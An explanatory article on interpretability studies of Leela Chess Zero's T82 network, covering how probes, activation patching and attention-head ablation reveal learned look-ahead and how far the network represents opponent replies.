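# Learned look-ahead and predicted opponent replies in chess-playing neural networks

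## How a chess network picks a move without searching

Chess programs usually choose a move by *search*, comparing several possible lines of play. Some neural networks play strong chess without search, using a fixed series of calculations to turn a position into a move. Researchers who examined one such network found signs of *learned look-ahead*: in certain positions, the numbers inside the network carry information about moves that neither side has played yet, and the network's choice of move depends on that information. It is much less clear how far the network represents the opponent's future moves, or what such a representation would amount to.

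Most of this research concerns Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine that follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Each engine's neural network has two main outputs. One is the *policy*, a probability for every legal move, and a network that produces it is a *policy network*. The other comes from the *value head*, which estimates how the game will end. AlphaZero's value head gave a single number, the expected result, while Leela's gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The simplest way to play without search is to choose the move with the highest policy probability.

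### How search trains the policy

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone. Its network starts with random parameters, and the program plays games against itself. Before each move it runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position.

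Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set out the version that Leela uses. For each move *a* in a position *s*, the search stores the probability P that the policy gave to the move, the number of visits N that the move has received so far, and the average value Q of the positions below it. Each time the search passes through the tree, it follows the move with the highest

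Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(visits to all moves in s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where c sets how much weight the policy's opinion carries. A move therefore attracts visits if it has turned out well, or if the policy rates it highly and the search has hardly tried it. On reaching a new position, the search runs the network on it once, takes the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss, and passes this number back up the path. The sign changes at every step, because a good position for one side is a bad one for the other.

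When the search stops, each move's share of the visits becomes the training target for the policy. If the search spent 420 of 600 visits on one move, 120 on another and 60 on a third, the policy should have given them 70%, 20% and 10%. Silver and colleagues adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (1, 0 or −1), v is the value the network predicted, π(a) is the share of visits that move *a* received and p(a) is the probability the policy gave it. The last term keeps the parameters small. The middle term is lowest when the policy matches the visit shares, so the network learns to approximate in one run what the search found in several hundred runs. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

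This training favours a policy that takes the opponent's replies into account, since the visit shares depend on positions reached after those replies. However, the target covers only the moves of the side whose turn it is, not the opponent's reply. In the training games, the program always plays against itself.

### One forward pass through the network

In normal play, the trained network still guides a search, which in AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second (DeepMind, 2018). Such an engine clearly considers future moves, because its search visits them one after another. Research on look-ahead therefore studies the network without the search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) gave Leela's network a position and studied a single *forward pass*, one run from input to output. Any information about later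 moves must then come from calculations inside the network.

Jenner and colleagues used T82-768x15x24h, the strongest officially supported Leela network when they began, though stronger ones have appeared since. Sandmann and colleagues later studied the same network. Its training differed slightly from AlphaZero's because it learned from an earlier model's search records instead of its own games. As its name indicates, the network represents each square of the board with 768 numbers and has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each. Jenner and colleagues count 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues give about 95 million.

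T82 is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each token. T82 treats each of the 64 squares as a token. These numbers are the network's *activations*, and every layer updates them. Squares exchange information through *attention heads*. Each head assigns a weight to every ordered pair of squares (64 × 64 = 4,096 weights), which determines how much information one square takes from the other. The network has 360 heads, so a forward pass uses about 1.5 million attention weights. Any square can take information from any other within one layer. Leela's older networks were convolutional, so each square drew on its neighbours step by step, and according to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), they had trouble with ideas involving distant squares.

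The final stage turns squares into moves. For every square, the network computes one list of numbers for the square as a *source*, where a move starts, and another for the square as a *target*, where the piece lands. The score of a move is the product of the two lists:

score(source → target) = q(source) · k(target)

The network then discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. (Pawn promotions need some extra machinery.) *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the same "from-to" design in Leela's newer networks. Each move's score depends directly on the activations of only two squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about *future* moves on the squares of those moves, and they used this guess to decide where to look. The value head, by contrast, combines all 64 squares. It shares the 15 layers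 with the policy, and Jenner and colleagues report in the conference version of their paper that their results also hold for the value output.

### Whose pieces, whose turn

The input describes the pieces with 12 grids of ones and zeros, one for each type of piece on each side. The grids label the side to move "player" and the other side "opponent", whichever color is to move. Leela turns the board so that the player always has the same edge.

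It is therefore the player's turn in any forward pass. The position after the player's move, in which the opponent must reply, would be a separate input with the labels exchanged and the board turned round. The engine feeds such positions to the network during a search, but the studies of a single forward pass do not. In those studies, any information about the reply has to come from a position in which it is not the opponent's turn and the opponent may not yet be able to make that move.

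The original T82 also receives the seven preceding positions of the game. Jenner and colleagues retrained it to work without them, because their experiments need slightly altered positions and it would have been hard to construct a plausible history for each. The retrained network was as strong as the original. Sandmann and colleagues kept the history for most of their experiments and recovered it by replaying the games their puzzles came from.

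### A three-move example

Jenner and colleagues explain their experiments with a puzzle from Lichess, a free chess website. White is to move, and only one move wins:

1. White's knight goes to g6.
2. Black's pawn takes the knight on g6, which is Black's only response.
3. White's rook goes from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate.

A *move* here is one turn by one side, which chess players call a half-move or ply. The network is choosing for the side that plays the 1st and 3rd moves, and the 2nd is the opponent's *reply*. The whole line, in which both sides play their best moves, is the *principal variation*. The 1st move sacrifices a knight and makes sense only because of the 3rd. The 1st and 2nd moves both land on g6, which is common when one side sacrifices a piece. This shared target square makes it harder to distinguish information about the reply from information about the 1st move.

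### Probes, patching and ablation

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read one piece of information out of a network's activations. To find out whether T82 represents the 3rd move, they record its activations on thousands of puzzles and train the probe to name the square on which the 3rd move lands. In the example the right answer is h4. The probe that Jenner and colleagues built gives every square *y* a score which, leaving aside a constant, is

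score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(g6))

where h(y) stands for the 768 activations on square *y*, h(g6) for those on the target square of the 1st move, and U and V for two matrices that the training adjusts. The square with the highest score is the prediction. They trained on 70% of their puzzles and tested on the rest. Because a probe might learn to solve some of the puzzles by itself, they also trained probes on a copy of the network with random parameters. If the probe does much better on the real network than on the random copy, the real activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract. The network may still make no use of it.

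*Activation patching* tests whether the network uses particular information when it chooses a move. It requires a second, nearly identical position in which the winning move no longer works. In the example, Jenner and colleagues changed what stands on h6, a square on the same file as h4, where a piece can block a rook. They ran the network on both positions. Then they reran it on the original, overwrote the activations at one square after one layer with those from the altered position, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If doing this at h4 makes the probability of the knight move fall sharply, the choice must have depended on something at h4 that the alteration changed. In the middle layers, h4 did turn out to matter. With 64 squares and 15 layers, one puzzle allows 960 such tests.

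The usual measure of the damage is the *log odds reduction*, which is the fall in ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct move. When Jenner and colleagues patched the target square of the 3rd move in layer 10, the log odds of the correct move fell by 1.88 on average. A fall of 1.88 divides the odds by e^1.88, or about 6.6, which takes a probability of 50% to about 13%, 90% to 58%, and 99% only to 94%. One therefore needs to know the starting probability as well as the log odds reduction to tell whether the network would have switched to another move.

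The test reveals little about look-ahead in particular if the altered position differs crudely from the original, because many activations then change at once. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece. They kept those that pushed T82's probability for the winning move below 10% but lowered that move's log odds by no more than 0.2 in a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They also discarded alterations that made the player's position much better, since these often just create a more attractive move elsewhere. From the rest, they chose the candidate that changed the weak network's output least. They reasoned that such an alteration should have little effect on a shallow rule of thumb but should affect a calculation that runs through the later moves.

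*Ablation* is a blunter method, in which researchers set part of the network to zero and check what gets worse. Among T82's attention heads, Jenner and colleagues identified 29 whose weights follow the lines along which a rook moves. In the example, one would zero the weights in all of these heads that carry information from h4 to other squares, except the weight for d4, where the rook starts. The network can then still represent the rook's move to h4, but it loses a route for working out what a rook on h4 would attack. If the probability of the knight move drops, the network was relying on that route. Zeroing weights can also harm a network for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, so for comparison, Jenner and colleagues ran the same ablation on heads for other types of piece, and on a random square.

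### How strong the network is on its own

Elo ratings measure chess strength and run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans. The ratings of Leela's networks without search come from different pools of opponents.

| Network | Move chosen by | Rating | Opponents and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela network slightly smaller than T82 (Jenner and colleagues) | Policy | Above 2600 in blitz and rapid | Lichess, May 2024 |
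| T82 (Sandmann and colleagues) | Policy | 2306 bullet, 2099 blitz, 2237 rapid (each ±45) | Lichess, other bots only, 28 October 2026 |
| T82 (Sandmann and colleagues) | Policy | 2268 (±25) | Tournament with weaker versions of itself and one other Leela network |
| Newer Leela network, 191 million parameters (Monroe and colleagues) | Policy | 2374 (±37) | Tournament of networks without search, 2026 |
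| The same | Value | 2466 (±36) | The same |

The drop from 2600 to about 2200 on Lichess is surprising because Jenner and colleagues expected T82 to be somewhat stronger than the network behind the 2024 bot. The test conditions may explain part of the drop. Sandmann and colleagues' bots could play only other bots, and the bots chose their first five moves at random, weighted by the policy's probabilities, which weakens play. By any of these ratings, T82 is strong by amateur standards but much weaker than Leela with search.

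To play by value instead of policy, the tester makes each legal move in turn, runs the network on the resulting position and compares the values. It is the opponent's turn in each of these positions, so the tester picks the move that leads to the lowest value. Monroe and colleagues estimate that this takes about 20 forward passes per move. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) puts the advantage over the policy at about 150 Elo on puzzles. Value play gives the network the positions in which the opponent must reply, so the policy's single pass is the cleaner test of look-ahead.

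## Evidence that the network represents its own later moves

A network could find a good move in one forward pass by applying many learned rules about the present position, without any information about later moves. For example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once is often well placed, and a network can recognise such a fork without working out what happens next. Jenner and colleagues took this possibility seriously, partly because earlier research suggests that networks of this type tend to add up the results of many short calculations. They investigated whether T82 does more than apply such rules.

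### Look-ahead and search

Jenner and colleagues use the term *look-ahead* only for representing specific future moves along the best line of play. In the example, White gives up a knight on g6 and then mates with the rook on h4. To count as look-ahead, the activations would have to carry information about the rook's move before White has moved, and disrupting this information would have to make the network less likely to choose the knight move. A general tendency to point rooks at the enemy king would not count.

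This is a modest definition. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, a podcast interview with Filan, Jenner said that his team would ideally have found a search tree inside the network but had to settle for something much broader. The definition does not specify a procedure, so the network might calculate backward from the mate on h4 to the knight move that makes it possible, or forward from the knight move to the mate. The experiments do not distinguish between the two.

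*Search* also requires the network to compare several lines of play. Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles with one clearly best line, so their results cannot show that T82 searches. In a post about their paper, Jenner described how a network could look ahead without searching. It might follow one promising line and, if that line fails, fall back on a safe-looking move by rule of thumb.

Jenner suspects that T82 sometimes compares lines, and he told Filan about an informal test of a few positions in which either of two moves begins a mating sequence. When his team interfered with one of the moves, the network still evaluated the position as winning. When they interfered with both, the evaluation fell by more than the two separate effects combined. This would be expected if the evaluation depended on at least one of the lines being available. The team never published the test because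 they had no easy way to find many suitable puzzles.

### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

Jenner and colleagues do not claim that T82 always looks ahead, since even strong human players do not calculate in every position. They wanted positions where rules of thumb were likely to fail, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles from human games. In each puzzle, only one move preserves the player's advantage. Each puzzle in this set also comes with a principal variation at least three moves long. Most of these variations contain two moves by the player, some contain three, and a few contain more.

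Jenner and colleagues kept a puzzle only if it met these conditions:

- A much weaker Leela network, Little Demon 2, gave no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation.
- T82 gave at least 50% to every one of those moves.
- The opponent's reply was easy to predict, so that there was a single 3rd move to look for.

The condition on the weak network applies to the later moves as well as the first. In the example, Little Demon 2 must give a low probability to the knight move and, once the pawn has taken the knight, to the rook move that gives mate. Jenner and colleagues used a weak network rather than Lichess's difficulty ratings because they wanted to measure what is difficult for networks, and the ratings reflect how human players fare on each puzzle.

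The researchers used only puzzles that T82 solved, because they needed to know which line to look for. When the network picks a wrong move, its activations may represent one of many wrong continuations instead of the single right one. This condition also excludes positions where the network represents the winning line but plays something else, a possibility central to the later work of Sandmann and colleagues.

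About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Most of the others were dropped because the weak network could solve them. Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and say they did not adjust them to improve the experimental results. Their decision to filter by difficulty, however, was less independent of the results. According to their post, early experiments on ordinary tactical puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects, and the results became cleaner as soon as they discarded the puzzles that the weak network could solve. The reported effect sizes therefore describe positions in which the effects are unusually easy to see, though this does not make the effects spurious.

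### Alterations that only the strong network responds to

The same two networks helped to choose the altered positions for activation patching. At first, the team took the replacement activations from other puzzles in the set, but this made so many parts of T82 appear important that the results did not help to locate anything. Small changes made by hand worked better if they spoiled the best move in a non-obvious way. The team then used Little Demon 2 to automate the choice. When a change made Little Demon 2 also rate the winning move lower, the move's flaw was often obvious, such as an enemy pawn attacking the square where the piece lands.

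The change in the example, on h6, is much subtler. When Black's pawn takes on g6, it leaves the h-file, and the rook on h4 can then attack the king along that file. With a piece on h6, the knight can still go to g6 and the pawn can still take it, but the rook is blocked and no longer gives mate. A rule based only on the knight's immediate surroundings could easily miss the difference.

The study uses only alterations that change T82's preferred move. Patching therefore shows which squares and layers the effect passes through between the input and the chosen move, not whether the alteration has an effect.

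### Patching the square where the rook will land

In the example, patching does the most damage at h6 in the early layers, at h4 in the middle layers, and at g6 in the late layers. Jenner and colleagues expected the effects at h6 and g6. The input differs only at h6, so every later difference must originate there. The network computes the score of the knight move from g6 and the square the knight leaves, so any effect must eventually reach one of those two squares. The network's design gives h4 no similar role, but an effect there would be expected if the network looks ahead.

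The same pattern appears in the averages over all the puzzles. In layer 10, the average log odds reduction for the target square of the 3rd move is 1.88 (±0.04). For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest reduction in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. The average of these maxima is only 0.55 (±0.01). A reduction of 0.55 lowers a probability of 50% to about 37%, while a reduction of 1.88 lowers it to about 13%.

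This comparison is demanding because the researchers looked at the effects of all 61 squares and then chose the one with the largest effect. Many squares matter in a tactical position, such as the king's square or the square of a piece that defends it. The target square of the 3rd move still had, on average, more than three times the effect of the chosen square, which is hard to explain by a tendency of pieces to land on important squares.

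Individual puzzles vary a good deal around these averages. Jenner told Filan that the effects are usually large where they appear, but that some puzzles show practically none. His team looked at some of these puzzles and could often find a reason, though he conceded that such after-the-fact explanations might not convince readers. It also remains unexplained why the starting square of the 3rd move matters much less than its landing square, and why the squares of the opponent's reply do not stand out in the same way.

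Patching also does not show what information the activations on h4 carry. They might represent that the rook will go to h4 and give mate, or something simpler, such as whether the file between h4 and the king is open. A network that recognised a familiar mating pattern would need that simpler fact too.

Another limit is that Jenner and colleagues tested only whether the information at a square was *necessary* for the result, not whether it was *sufficient*. The blog post *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024) explains that putting activations from the altered position into the original tests necessity. To test sufficiency, one could copy the activations on h4 from the original position into the altered one. If the network then chose the knight move again, the information on h4 would be sufficient to restore it.

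### How information gets from h4 to g6

If h4 matters in the middle layers and g6 determines the score at the end, something has to carry information from one to the other. Jenner and colleagues looked for it by patching the output of one attention head at a time. Of the 360 heads, L12H12, the 12th head in the 12th layer, had by far the largest average effect.

The attention head L12H12 often puts a large weight on moving information from the target square of the 3rd move to the target square of the 1st (from h4 to g6 in the example). This weight is the largest of the head's 4,096 in 29.8% of puzzles, compared with about 0.02% expected if the largest weight fell on a random pair of squares.

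Jenner and colleagues then set only this weight, one of about 1.5 million attention weights, to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to about 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights in the head to zero instead had a much smaller effect, though it had the larger effect in the minority of puzzles where the reply lands on a different square from the first move.

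Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", meaning from the square of a later move in the game to the square of an earlier one. Within the network, the information passes from one layer to the next as usual. The head's position in layer 12 fits the patching results well, since the target square of the 3rd move has a large effect around layers 10 and 11, and the target square of the 1st move has the largest effect after layer 12.

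L12H12 cannot be the whole mechanism, because removing the attention weight lowers the log odds by less than 1.5 in most puzzles. Other heads may carry the same information, or the network may choose its move in another way. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* also points out that an attention weight indicates where a head takes information from, while a separate calculation determines what information the head passes on. The ablation therefore shows that the choice sometimes depends on a link from h4 to g6, but not whether that link carries information about a future rook move or only about the h-file.

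L12H12 is about as important for the value head, measured by the log odds of a win, as for the policy. Another attention head, L14H3, has a large effect on the value but not on the policy.

### Working out what the rook would attack

The network has to establish that a rook on h4 would be useful before it can use information about h4 to choose the knight move. The heads that follow the movements of particular pieces may help with this. Besides the 29 rook heads, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads and 27 bishop heads by inspecting random positions. All three types are spread fairly evenly through the 15 layers.

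The analysis leaves out pawns, kings and queens for practical reasons. Pawns capture differently from how they move, and different heads seem to handle captures and other moves. Too few puzzles begin with a king move. The network has at most a handful of queen heads, perhaps because it combines rook and bishop heads to represent a queen.

Jenner and colleagues tested the hypothesis that T82 uses these heads to work out what a piece would do after its 3rd move. In the heads for the moving piece, they blocked all information leaving that move's target square, except through the connection to the piece's starting square.

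The puzzle with the rook on h4 only illustrates this ablation, because its principal variation ends with mate on the 3rd move. Jenner and colleagues measured the effect on puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the 3rd move, because these leave further consequences to work out. The ablation lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. It affects far more puzzles than ablating a single weight in L12H12, but it also removes many more weights.

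Blocking the same square in the heads for other types of piece had little effect, and so did blocking a random square in the heads for the correct type. T82 relies on the heads for the type of piece that will arrive on h4, even though that piece is still on another square. If h4 mattered only as a location, the bishop and knight heads should matter too.

Something other than look-ahead could still explain this result. If the rook can already reach h4 in the starting position, the network might connect the rook with h4 because that move is available now. The heads that follow piece movements probably also do many simpler jobs, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge. The random square is also a weaker comparison than the one they used for patching. The patching experiment compared the target square of the 3rd move with the most influential of 61 other squares, whereas a random square will often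 have nothing to do with the tactic. A stricter test would block the same heads at a square that is important to the puzzle but that no piece will move to.

### Reading the rook's move with a probe

The interventions show that T82 depends on certain squares and connections, but linking these to future moves requires interpretation. A probe tests more directly whether the activations identify the 3rd move. Jenner and colleagues modelled their probe on the head L12H12, which often gives a large weight to the pair of target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. A similar calculation might therefore pick out the 3rd move's target square when given the 1st move's.

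The probe gives each square *y* the score (U h(y)) · (V h(t₁)), where t₁ is the target square of the 1st move. To predict t₃, the target square of the 3rd, it turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = exp(score(y)) / Σ exp(score(z))

The sum runs over all 64 squares *z*. The matrix U reduces the 768 activations on the candidate square to 32 numbers, and V does the same for the target square of the first move. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A high total means that the activations on the two squares fit the pattern the probe learned in training.

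The probe is *bilinear*, meaning its score is linear in the activations of each of the two squares when the other's activations are held fixed. In the example, T82's policy output gives g6 as the target of the first move, and the probe should then pick h4.

Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer. Their accuracy mostly rises through the network and reaches 92% (±1) after layer 12. On the copy of T82 with random parameters, the same kind of probe reaches only 15% (±2). A blind guess among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so the probe can get some useful information even from the random copy, probably because the input already contains the location of the pieces and the squares a piece could reach from each square.

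The probe's low score on the random copy and its design both make it unlikely that the probe solves the puzzles by itself. U and V together contain only about 49,000 numbers, and each score depends on only two squares. Whether a rook on h4 gives mate also depends on the rook on d4, the black king, the pawn that takes the knight, and the king's possible escape squares. The probe has no access to those squares, so if it picks h4 reliably, the activations on h4 and g6 must already reflect a good deal about the rest of the board.

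The activations need not represent the 3rd move itself. For example, T82 might mark every square from which one of the player's pieces could give a dangerous check, and separately mark g6 as the site of a sacrifice. The probe could learn that these two marks usually go together and predict the 3rd move from them, even if the network never combines them. Comparing T82 with the random copy does not rule this out, because the random copy lacks these marks too.

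The 92% also refers only to the target square, where the piece lands, as do the accuracies that the paper reports layer by layer. The paper's abstract describes the probe as predicting the move, which would also require the source square, where the piece comes from. Jenner and colleagues trained a second probe for the source square, with the same form but its own matrices. Given the 3rd move's target square t₃, it scores each candidate source square y by (U′ h(y)) · (V′ h(t₃)). This probe is given the true target square in training and the first probe's prediction in testing. In the example, the first probe should give h4 as the target and the second should give d4 as the source.

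A probe cannot show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Jenner told Filan that his team had tried to test this by removing from the activations the direction that the probe relies on. This often made T82 play worse, but unrelated changes to the activations did about as much harm, so the test showed little. Changing the represented 3rd move and getting the network to choose a different 1st move to suit it would be more convincing, but Jenner said his team had no such result.

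He regards the two kinds of evidence as complementary. The probe plainly concerns future moves but shows only a correlation. The interventions show that particular activations affect the choice of move, but it takes further argument to show that these activations concern future moves. That argument is fairly strong because the experiments agree on the same squares. Activations on h4 affect the choice of the knight move, a head links h4 to g6, and the activations on the two squares are enough to identify h4 as the next destination. Each finding could be explained without look-ahead, but a single alternative explanation would have to cover all of them.

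### Selected puzzles and ordinary positions

All these figures come from puzzles that the researchers selected for difficulty, for having one clear line of play, and for T82's success in solving them. They chose the puzzles using the networks' outputs, without looking at the activations on h4 or any similar square, so the selection alone could not have produced the contrast between the 3rd move's target square and the other squares. The selection does limit how far the results generalise. For example, the probe could not score 92% in positions where the opponent has several good replies that call for different 3rd moves.

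In a comment on the post by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner wrote that the look-ahead mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, though his team had not measured this systematically. He added that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in normal positions, which add up over a game. Look-ahead could therefore be decisive in a sharp tactical puzzle but explain only a small part of how well the network plays.

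Look-ahead may also take place in ordinary positions without much effect on the network's choice of move. Jenner told Filan that this was his best guess, since it is probably hard for a network to switch a calculation off completely. Where simple rules are enough to identify the right move, the network would still choose it even if the look-ahead were disrupted. The interventions would then miss the look-ahead, because they detect a calculation only when the output depends on it.

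Jenner and colleagues called their findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in neural networks in their first preprint, and "clear evidence" of it in the conference version. They do not claim in either version to know the algorithm. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025) later reported signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues replaced the components of Leela's layers with sparse approximations, in which only a few elements are active at a time, to trace how tactical information reaches the chosen move. They report that the network processes this information in parallel, which is consistent with the design of its policy output.

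## What the network represents of the opponent's reply

The rook mates on h4 only because Black's pawn has left h7, where it stood between h4 and the king on h8. Any calculation that ends in this mate must somehow account for that pawn capturing on g6.

T82 takes the opponent's reply into account. The altered position that Jenner and colleagues used for patching differs from the original only on h6. As long as the pawn is on h7, it blocks the file, so a piece on h6 makes no difference to whether a rook on h4 attacks the king. The change still sharply lowers T82's probability for the knight move, so its choice depends on a square that matters to the rook's attack only after the opponent has replied.

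This does not show that T82 represents the capture as a future move. In a discussion under the post by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner mentioned that a network could learn a simpler fact. With the king on h8 and the other pieces where they are, the pawn on h7 is "effectively pinned", so it does not really protect g6. A network that had learned this could give up the knight without representing the pawn anywhere except on h7.

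Three claims about the opponent's reply need separate evidence. The weakest is that the network's activations contain the reply, so a probe can decode it. A stronger claim is that the network uses this information to choose its current move. The strongest is that the network predicts the reply by computing which move is best for the opponent.

### Puzzles with an obvious reply

The existing puzzles are poorly suited to testing any of these claims, because Jenner and colleagues selected them to study the player's own moves and kept only those where a very small network easily finds the opponent's reply. This weak network, Little Demon 2, had to give the reply a probability of at least 50% and the player's first move less than 10%. Diogo Cruz, who reused the puzzles in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, reports stricter thresholds of more than 70% for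 the reply and less than 5% for the first move. Both accounts describe the same set of about 22,000 puzzles, and Cruz does not explain the difference.

The player's moves had to be hard for the same network, so the puzzles combine moves that only a strong network finds with replies that almost any network finds. Jenner explained to Filan that the condition on the reply kept the 3rd move unambiguous. Cruz describes the condition as a way to focus on the network's own moves, because the opponent's moves could "confound the analysis".

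The selection also raised the share of puzzles in which the 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square, from 47% in the original 900,000 to 83%. Jenner and colleagues explain that the player often sacrifices a piece, which the opponent takes, and that such sacrifices may be especially hard for the weak network to find. The opponent's reply lands on a different square from the 1st move in only about 3,800 of the 22,500 selected puzzles.

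This overlap makes some results impossible to interpret. Across the whole set, a probe that always gave the first move's target square would correctly predict the reply's target square 83% of the time, without any information about the opponent.

### Reading the reply from the activations

Cruz dealt with the overlap by sorting the puzzles by the target squares of their moves. Each move gets a digit, and moves that land on the same square share a digit. The example is a 112 puzzle, because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands elsewhere. In a 12345 puzzle, all five moves land on different squares, so a probe cannot predict the opponent's target squares by reusing the player's.

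Cruz trained probes to predict the target squares of the moves in 12345 puzzles. The probes predicted both the player's and the opponent's squares with high accuracy, which generally peaked at layer 13. This is the best evidence that T82's activations contain the opponent's reply.

The same probes also predicted the 1st and 2nd moves fairly well on a network with random parameters. Cruz suggests that this may reflect inherent biases or common patterns in chess openings. Openings are an unlikely explanation, since the puzzles are tactical positions and a network with random parameters has learned nothing about openings. The probes more likely use information from the input, since even a random network's activations contain information about where the pieces stand. If the 1st move gives check, for example, the king often steps to a neighbouring square, so a probe that can locate the king can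 narrow the 2nd move to a few candidates.

For this reason, the probe's accuracy on the real network overstates how much T82 has computed about the reply. The margin over the random network is a better measure, and the random network's higher score on the 2nd move narrows that margin. Jenner and colleagues' probes of the random network did badly on the 3rd move, so the input evidently contains much less information about that move.

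The 4th move, which is also the opponent's, has no such advantage. Cruz found it harder to read than the player's 5th move, even though accuracy otherwise falls with distance. This is odd if the network follows the line one move at a time, because the 5th move answers the 4th, so a mistake about the 4th should usually lead to a mistake about the 5th. Cruz takes the result as a sign that the network may represent the opponent's moves less directly, or with more uncertainty, than its own.

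Another possible explanation is that the puzzles were selected to have a predictable reply only at the 2nd move. At the 4th move, the opponent may have several similarly good moves that all allow the same 5th move. For example, if a king can flee to two squares and the same queen move gives mate in both cases, the 5th move is certain even though the 4th is not. A probe would then do badly on the 4th move however well the network represented the opponent's options, because the principal variation lists only one of them.

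Jenner raised a more general form of this problem in his team's post. The team first thought of probing for future board positions, but it was unclear what the probe should detect. A network might represent only the most likely future position, a probability for each plausible one, or a separate future for each move it could make now. The same question applies to replies. Black takes on g6 only if White's knight goes there, and another first move would call for another reply. Cruz's probes test only for the reply in the principal variation, so they cannot show whether T82 also represents replies to the moves it does not choose.

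The timing of the peak also doesn't show how T82 arrives at the reply. If the network worked forward through the line, the reply should become readable at an earlier layer than the move that answers it. Cruz reports that both sides' moves are easiest to read around layer 13, which gives no sign of this order, but the network may have computed them several layers earlier.

### Patching the reply's square

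When Jenner and colleagues patched activations square by square, the squares of the 2nd move (the opponent's reply) did not stand out as the target square of the 3rd move did. To check whether overlap between the target squares of the 1st and 2nd moves was hiding an effect, they repeated the analysis on the puzzles where those squares differ. In that analysis, the reply's target square is one of the "other squares", for which they report only the largest effect in each puzzle. The average of these maxima is therefore only an upper bound on the average effect for the reply's target square.

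Cruz measured the opponent's replies separately. A 2nd or 4th move with its own target square did not have what Cruz considers a significant direct role in any group of puzzles. The starting squares of the moving pieces, including that of the piece that replies (h7 in the example), did not have one either.

A comparison between puzzle types supports this finding. Cruz ranked the three-move puzzles by how much damage it does to patch the target square of the 3rd move:

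| Type | What happens | Effect of patching the 3rd move's target square |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent takes the piece that has just moved | Largest |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Intermediate |
| 122 | The player takes the piece that has just replied | Smallest |

In a 122 puzzle, the reply and the 3rd move share a target square. Patching that square does the least damage in these puzzles, although it should do more than in the other puzzles if T82 stored important information about both moves there. Similarly, patching the target square of the 5th move has barely any effect when the opponent's 4th move lands there too, and a stronger effect when the 4th move lands on a new square.

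The table also shows that the later move's square matters most to T82 when the reply captures the piece that has just moved, even though the reply's own square shows no separate effect. Jenner and colleagues found the same contrast between their two groups of puzzles and suggest that some parts of the network may specialise in sacrifices. The kind of reply thus affects how T82 handles the rest of the line, but T82 could be recognising a sacrifice without predicting the capture.

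Some puzzles of the 112 type test more directly whether T82 takes the reply's consequences into account. In these, the player's 3rd move lands on the square that the replying piece has just left, which that piece still occupies in the starting position. Cruz found no significant difference in the effects of patching between these and other 112 puzzles. T82 apparently relies on the 3rd move's target square whether or not the reply has to vacate it first. However, the network might represent only that its piece could capture something on that square, which would not require representing the opposing piece as gone.

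### Why patching might miss the reply

Jenner and colleagues are unsure why the reply's square matters so little. One possible reason they give is that the reply in their puzzles is usually obvious. T82 might find an obvious reply by a simple rule, and might do so in several places at once, so that no single square is necessary.

This explanation fits the puzzles for which they proposed it, but two of Cruz's results count against it as a full explanation. First, the 4th move also shows no significant direct role, although nothing in the selection makes it obvious. Second, Cruz assembled another 2,200 puzzles with seven moves and, to find enough of them, dropped the requirement that the weak network find the reply. The 2nd move had no significant direct role in these puzzles either. Neither result is decisive, because tactical puzzles tend to proceed by checks and captures, which leave the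 opponent few options even when the puzzles aren't selected for obvious replies.

The other suggestion is that the 1st move does not look worse to a network that overlooks the opponent's best reply. Suppose that the player judges a move *m* by the reply *r* that leaves the player worst off:

value(m) = min over r of value(m, r)

Removing the lowest-valued reply either raises this minimum or leaves it unchanged. The example is an extreme case because the knight gives check on g6 and Black's only legal move is to capture it with the pawn. If T82 did not account for that capture, it would evaluate the knight move as immediate mate. It would then not lower the move's probability, so the log odds reduction would be zero or negative.

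This argument is sound but incomplete, because it treats the reply only as an obstacle. In many puzzles, the reply also makes the 3rd move work. If T82 calculated the line one move at a time, damaging its representation of the reply should also damage its representation of the 3rd move, and so lower the odds of the 1st. The two effects work in opposite directions, so they could cancel out on average even if T82 makes considerable use of the reply.

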